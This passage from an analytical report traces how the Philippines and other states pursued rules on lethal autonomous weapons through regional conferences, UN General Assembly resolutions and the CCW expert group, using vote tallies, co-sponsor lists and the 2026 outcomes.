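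Manalo's more modest goal of helping states send in their views had mixed results. Excluding the United States and Russia, twelve Indo-Pacific states replied in time for the Secretary-General's 2024 report, half the number that came to Manila. They included Fiji and Kiribati, the kind of states the organisers wanted the world to hear from, but not Palau. Singapore and the Philippines were the only ASEAN members among them. Some of the twelve, such as Australia and Japan, would surely have replied anyway.

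### What the Philippines wants

The Philippines' position is less absolute than Manalo's talk of outlawing fully autonomous weapons implies. Gomez said the country wants both to limit the spread of these weapons, especially among major powers, and to make sure it can use AI for its own defence. He called its stance more moderate than that of its most progressive partners.

Under the 2024 reply, the prohibitions would cover development, production and possession as well as use. States would also have to keep human control throughout a weapon's life, avoid data that amplifies gender or racial bias, and register and track autonomous weapons. To have meaningful control, people must be able to change the weapon's mission or switch it off, limit its targets and where and when it operates, and explain afterwards what it did.

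In its reply, the Philippines says that algorithms must never reduce human targets to data, but its list of prohibitions, unlike CARICOM's, does not include weapons that target people. The Philippines may have thought that its requirement for human control already covered the problem. But a government could keep an operator in charge of a weapon that identifies people from sensor data and claim to meet that requirement.

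It also asks states to distinguish lethal autonomous weapons from defensive systems that shoot down incoming aircraft and missiles. This is understandable because an interceptor may have only seconds to react and its target is already attacking. But the reply defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets autonomously, and such interceptors do this too. The exemption therefore depends on their defensive purpose, and states often disagree about who is defending.

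The Philippines differed from CARICOM on where to negotiate. It called the CCW the appropriate framework, and Manalo presented the draft protocol as a viable route to a treaty by 2026, the Secretary-General's target. Gomez said the major powers preferred the CCW because its consensus rule suits a state that wants to move slowly or not at all. He still recommended staying in the CCW while using initiatives in New York as leverage, and treated a separate treaty process as a fallback.

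### From Manila to Geneva and Seoul

On 4 March 2024, the Philippines held an event alongside the GGE's first session of the year to raise the meeting's concerns with the delegates who might write such a protocol. The panellists came from Pakistan, Singapore and Switzerland. Participants discussed the need to reach states outside the CCW and the importance of regional leadership.

That September, South Korea hosted the successor to the 2023 Hague summit on military AI, with the Netherlands and Singapore as co-hosts. At the summit, Charles Jose, a Philippine foreign ministry undersecretary, cited the Manila meeting and supported principles for responsible use. He also said that guidelines "should not impede" legally binding rules (Lee-Brago, 2024, *Summit tackles AI integration in military operations*). It was a sensible point to raise there, since a government that doesn't want a treaty can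 present voluntary principles as a substitute.

Paolo Marco Mapula, a Philippine diplomat in New York, made the same point at an informal Security Council meeting in April 2025 and again mentioned Manila. The following month, the Philippines and Kiribati spoke in a session on regional conferences at the New York consultations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

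By October 2025 the Philippines was supporting the talks in both cities. Mapula (2025), in *Thematic Debate on Cluster III*, told the First Committee that the process must lead to a "universally applicable, legally binding instrument". He said it should respect IHL, "human judgment, and human responsibility", but did not use the phrase "meaningful human control". He may have left it out for brevity, since the statement covered everything from landmines to small arms. But South Korea, which also wants a responsible chain of human command, would find his wording easier to accept.

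## How the conferences entered the General Assembly's resolutions, October 2023 to December 2026

In October 2023 Austria submitted a draft resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee, where it had previously raised the subject in a joint statement. The committee approved the draft on 1 November. On 22 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241, the Assembly's first on the subject.

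The Assembly requested very little in its resolution. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry, and it put the subject on its agenda for the following year. It did not call for a treaty or negotiations, and it wanted states to address the problem "in particular through" the GGE in Geneva.

The conferences appear in the seventh preambular paragraph, part of the opening section that gives reasons and requests no action. There the Assembly acknowledges the "important contribution" of international and regional meetings and names four from 2023: the summit in The Hague and the conferences hosted by Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago. It gives their hosts and dates but not their conclusions. The states that met in San José and Port of Spain had demanded a treaty, those in The Hague had not asked for new law,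 and Luxembourg's conference had apparently produced no agreed text. A government could therefore acknowledge all four meetings without agreeing with any of them. This made the paragraph easy to support but limited its value to the hosts.

### Objections from Iran and Russia

Two governments objected to the paragraph anyway. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Iran's representative told the committee that Iran would abstain on the draft, partly because of an event that "intentionally excludes certain member States from participation". Iran also thought that a global document should not acknowledge regional events.

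Iran didn't name the event, but it was probably thinking of the summit in The Hague, since Luxembourg's conference was open to the public and Iran dealt with the regional meetings separately. Its complaint about regional events applies directly to Costa Rica and to Trinidad and Tobago. The complaint has some merit, because a region that meets alone and then receives the whole Assembly's thanks may gain authority for views that most members had no part in forming. But it would be much stronger if the Assembly had mentioned the Belén Communiqué or CARICOM's declaration.

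Russia announced that it would vote against the seventh paragraph and against the resolution as a whole. Its representative did not discuss the conferences, but the other paragraphs Russia opposed suggest that it objected to involving people or institutions from outside the GGE, which it called "the only and best forum". Those paragraphs mentioned a Human Rights Council resolution, invited campaigners, scientists and companies to submit views, and provided for returning to the subject in 2024.

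Russia argued that all the key states working on the technology already take part in the GGE. This is a fair point, since rules written without those states might not affect the weapons that matter most. However, Russia also said that it opposed any legally binding instrument on these weapons. It preferred the GGE in Geneva partly for the expertise there and partly because the group works by consensus, which allowed Russia to block such an instrument.

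The United States also preferred to keep the talks in Geneva but voted in favour. Its delegate said that the Secretary-General's report could help the GGE if it was balanced and aimed at progress by consensus. Argentina welcomed the chance to hear from states that do not normally take part in the CCW, and reminded the committee that it had proposed a new protocol to that treaty. Governments like these could vote for the resolution without wanting to move the talks out of Geneva.

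The committee kept the paragraph and approved the draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against.

### Who put their names to the 2023 draft

Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) attributes the text to "a cross-regional group of states" and lists 43 co-sponsors, including Austria. Co-sponsoring is a better test of commitment than voting, because a government must choose to put its name on the text. Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, and the Philippines all co-sponsored it, though the Philippines' own conference was still six weeks away.

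The 43 co-sponsors came from four regions, but more than half (23) were European. Another 11 were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and seven were from Asia and the Pacific. Only two, Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone, were from Africa, which has more than a quarter of the UN's members.

Eight weeks after the region adopted its declaration, only five of CARICOM's 14 UN members co-sponsored the draft: Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, and Trinidad and Tobago. Jamaica, which had presented the declaration to the committee a month earlier on behalf of all 14, was not among them. The nine other states may have thought the text too weak to sponsor, or their small missions may not have got round to it. They are unlikely to have found such a mild text too demanding, since they had just called for a binding treaty.

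The roll call slightly supports the second explanation. Eleven CARICOM states voted in favour and none voted against or abstained. The other three, Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica and Grenada, did not vote, and they also missed the votes on landmines and cluster munitions at the same meeting. Antigua and Barbuda had co-sponsored the draft, so its absence can't have been a protest.

Five CARICOM states was still more than in October 2022, when only the Bahamas signed the joint statement, which made a comparably modest request. Four more governments added their names after the Port of Spain conference, and this is the best evidence that any of the three conferences brought new states into the group pressing the issue at the UN. It is not conclusive, because the Costa Rican conference and Austria's lobbying came in the same period.

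### How the votes changed

The Assembly adopted further resolutions in 2024 and 2025. The table gives the votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order. Each percentage is the votes in favour as a share of the total of all three.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Conferences and summits named in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 (93%) | 152–4–11 (91%) | The Hague, Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago |
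| 2024 | 161–3–13 (91%) | 166–3–15 (90%) | Philippines, Sierra Leone, Austria, South Korea |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 (92%) | 164–6–7 (93%) | None |

In 2026 the committee approved a fourth resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 163 votes in favour were seven more than in 2025, but this increase alone doesn't show whether opposition had shrunk.

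Plenary votes in favour rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, but the share in favour fell slightly because 17 more states took part and abstentions also rose. Supporters have sometimes read too much into these totals; the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, for example, welcomed the increase. Over three years the share in favour stayed between 90 and 93 per cent. Support was already very broad when the first resolution passed, so the later conferences could not have increased it much.

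The totals also don't show which states changed position. In the 2024 plenary, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and 15 states abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Six of the 15 were Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, which had all supported the first draft in committee. Human Rights Watch observes that many of the states opposing or abstaining have invested heavily in military AI. These six probably abstained mainly because they fear Russia, since a government that expects to face a larger army has more to lose from limits on weapons that could make up for its lack of soldiers.

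CARICOM states have voted consistently when present. None voted against or abstained in the 2024 plenary, and Grenada, which had missed the committee vote in 2023, was recorded in favour.

The Indo-Pacific was more divided before the Manila meeting and stayed divided after it. In the committee in 2023, India abstained on each of the four paragraphs that requested or decided something, then voted against the draft as a whole. China and North Korea abstained. A year later, India abstained, China abstained again, and North Korea voted against.

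Fiji moved in the opposite direction to India. It co-sponsored the 2023 draft, missed the committee vote and then abstained in the 2024 plenary. Investment in military AI probably does not explain the change, since Fiji is a small island state and had also sent its views to the Secretary-General that year. The Manila meeting probably had little to do with either country's change. Both changes came after it, but anyone who credits the meeting with India's move would also have to explain Fiji's.

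All ten states then in ASEAN voted for the 2023 draft, as did Australia, Japan and South Korea. A vote for the draft is weak evidence of a state's position on a treaty, because the Philippines and South Korea disagreed about human control but could both support a text that asked for a report.

### Manila, Freetown and Vienna in the 2024 resolution

The Assembly named a new set of meetings in resolution 79/62, which it adopted on 2 December 2024. It acknowledges the "latest regional conferences", held by the Philippines in Manila in December 2023 and by Sierra Leone on 17 and 18 April 2024. The resolution also names Austria's international conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April and South Korea's summit on military AI in September. It does not repeat the list in the previous resolution, from 2023, which included the Luxembourg and Port of Spain conferences.

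The drafters also added "State-led" before "international and regional conferences", perhaps to reassure governments that the Assembly was not endorsing events run by campaigners. If so, the distinction is slight, because campaigners had helped to organise the meetings in Port of Spain and Manila.

The resolution overlaps in part with what the conferences had discussed. CARICOM had asked for help for its members to take part in negotiations "meaningfully", and the Assembly now highlighted support for developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation". The 2023 text had mentioned proliferation to non-state actors, and the new one added "unauthorized recipients", which is closer to CARICOM's concern about diversion. Many other governments share both concerns, so the overlap does not prove that the Caribbean conference led the Assembly to include them.

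The resolution leaves out the more distinctive ideas and does not mention discrimination, marine life, or a ban on weapons that target people. It refers to "the role of humans in the use of force" rather than "meaningful human control". The Assembly did reaffirm that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL, which is the least demanding version of the two-tier approach and the one Luxembourg had adopted.

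The text comes closest to calling for a treaty where it notes the Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude negotiations" on a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. It does not endorse those calls, so states that opposed a treaty could treat the sentence as a record of the Secretary-General's opinion, but states that wanted one could still quote it later.

Austria's 2024 text had 27 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch, well below the previous year's total. It required more than the first text, because it created a set of talks in New York.

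### The New York consultations of May 2025

These were the first talks on the subject in New York to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The Assembly limited them to two days of "open informal consultations", where states would discuss the views in the Secretary-General's report but could not negotiate a text. It opened the consultations to all member and observer states, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry. It also invited the GGE's chair to brief the participants, and asked for the consultations to follow a GGE session if possible.

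States that feared a rival to the CCW had good reason to be reassured, because the Assembly required the talks to work "in full complementarity with" the GGE and to support its mandate. But it also told participants to discuss issues that the GGE might not have covered in detail. Caribbean and Pacific governments could now raise gangs, policing and damage to fisheries, which had never been central to a discussion about the conduct of war.

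According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), 96 states, about half the UN's membership, attended the May 2025 meeting. The Philippines and Kiribati spoke in a session on the regional conferences. The conferences had started as an alternative to a forum where many states were absent, and their hosts could now report to a meeting open to any state.

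States still disagreed after the session about where to negotiate. Australia and South Korea, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, continued to oppose a process outside the GGE. They were willing to talk in New York as long as the talks did not lead to negotiations there.

### The 2025 resolution drops the conferences

Resolution 80/57, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, names no regional or international conference. It mentions only the New York consultations, "with appreciation". The Assembly may not have meant anything by the omission, because the 2024 resolution had listed only the latest meetings and the Assembly may have had no new ones it wanted to add.

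Other changes suggest that the Assembly was deliberately moving back towards Geneva. In 2024 it had reaffirmed its own role in international peace and security and pointed to its "near universal membership". It left this out of the 2025 text. It asked more states to join the CCW and encouraged further exchanges, but did not schedule a second round of consultations. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "modest approach" and regretted that states had not set a form or purpose for the exchanges.

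The reference to the Secretary-General also became softer. The Assembly noted calls to "commence" negotiations, whereas a year earlier it had noted calls to conclude them. The change was partly realistic, since nobody could expect to finish a treaty by his 2026 deadline when talks had not begun. The new text also quoted the Secretary-General's remark that the work under the CCW was "moving in the right direction".

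Supporters of a treaty gave up a second meeting in New York. In return, the Assembly asked the parties to the CCW to work towards completing their draft elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In its earlier resolutions, the Assembly had not asked them to prepare for negotiations.

The list of sponsors changed at least as much as the text. Austria had 30 co-sponsors in 2025, but only seven other European states and Armenia were among them. Luxembourg, which had hosted the first of the three conferences, was no longer on the list, and neither were Germany, Italy, Norway and the Netherlands. The Netherlands was chairing the GGE and may have wanted to appear neutral, but this doesn't explain why the others left. Leaving the list doesn't necessarily mean that a state opposed the resolution.

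Latin America and the Caribbean now supplied the largest group of sponsors, 12 states, with Brazil, Colombia, Cuba and Venezuela among the newcomers. The number of CARICOM states in that group had fallen from five to two. No CARICOM state was among the 21 sponsors listed on the draft that the United Nations circulated in mid-October. Barbados and Trinidad and Tobago joined later.

The number of Indo-Pacific co-sponsors stayed at six. Fiji and the Maldives left, Tonga and Vanuatu joined, and Kiribati, New Zealand, the Philippines and Sri Lanka stayed. The Philippines was still the only ASEAN member among them. Palau, whose vice-president had spoken in Manila, co-sponsored neither the 2023 nor the 2025 draft. Sierra Leone's conference doesn't seem to have made much difference to African sponsorship either, because the only African co-sponsors in 2025 were again Sierra Leone and Cabo Verde.

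### Back to Geneva

The GGE had been working since 2024 on a "rolling text", a draft that the Dutch chair revised after each round of comments. The group's mandate was to agree by consensus on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the draft could become a treaty or something weaker. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

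These figures are a better guide to support for a treaty process than the votes in New York. Two months after 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate, 156 voted for the Assembly's resolution. The comparison is imperfect, because only parties to the CCW could easily act on Brazil's invitation and some states may have supported it without signing. Still, the gap is large, and it is consistent with how Australia and South Korea had voted for one text while resisting negotiations elsewhere.

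The GGE finished its work in early September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced a consensus among 128 states. The treaty has that many parties, so this probably means that none of them objected. Campaigners still criticised leading countries for stalling.

The parties then had to decide what to do with the text at their Review Conference in November, which reviews the whole treaty every few years. Around 100 countries backed talks aimed at producing rules by 2028, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The conference agreed to the talks and the date, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that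 it left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

Russia kept the word "negotiate" out of that agreement even though 164 states had voted in December 2025 for an Assembly resolution that referred to "future negotiations". The Assembly could request negotiations by majority vote, but it had sent the request to a forum where Russia could refuse it.

The decision also leaves most of the governments that adopted the Port of Spain declaration without a vote on whether the rules become binding, unless more of them join the CCW before 2028. Only a few Caribbean governments had joined by 2023. States outside the treaty can attend the talks as observers, as the Assembly encouraged them to do in 2024, but observers cannot vote.
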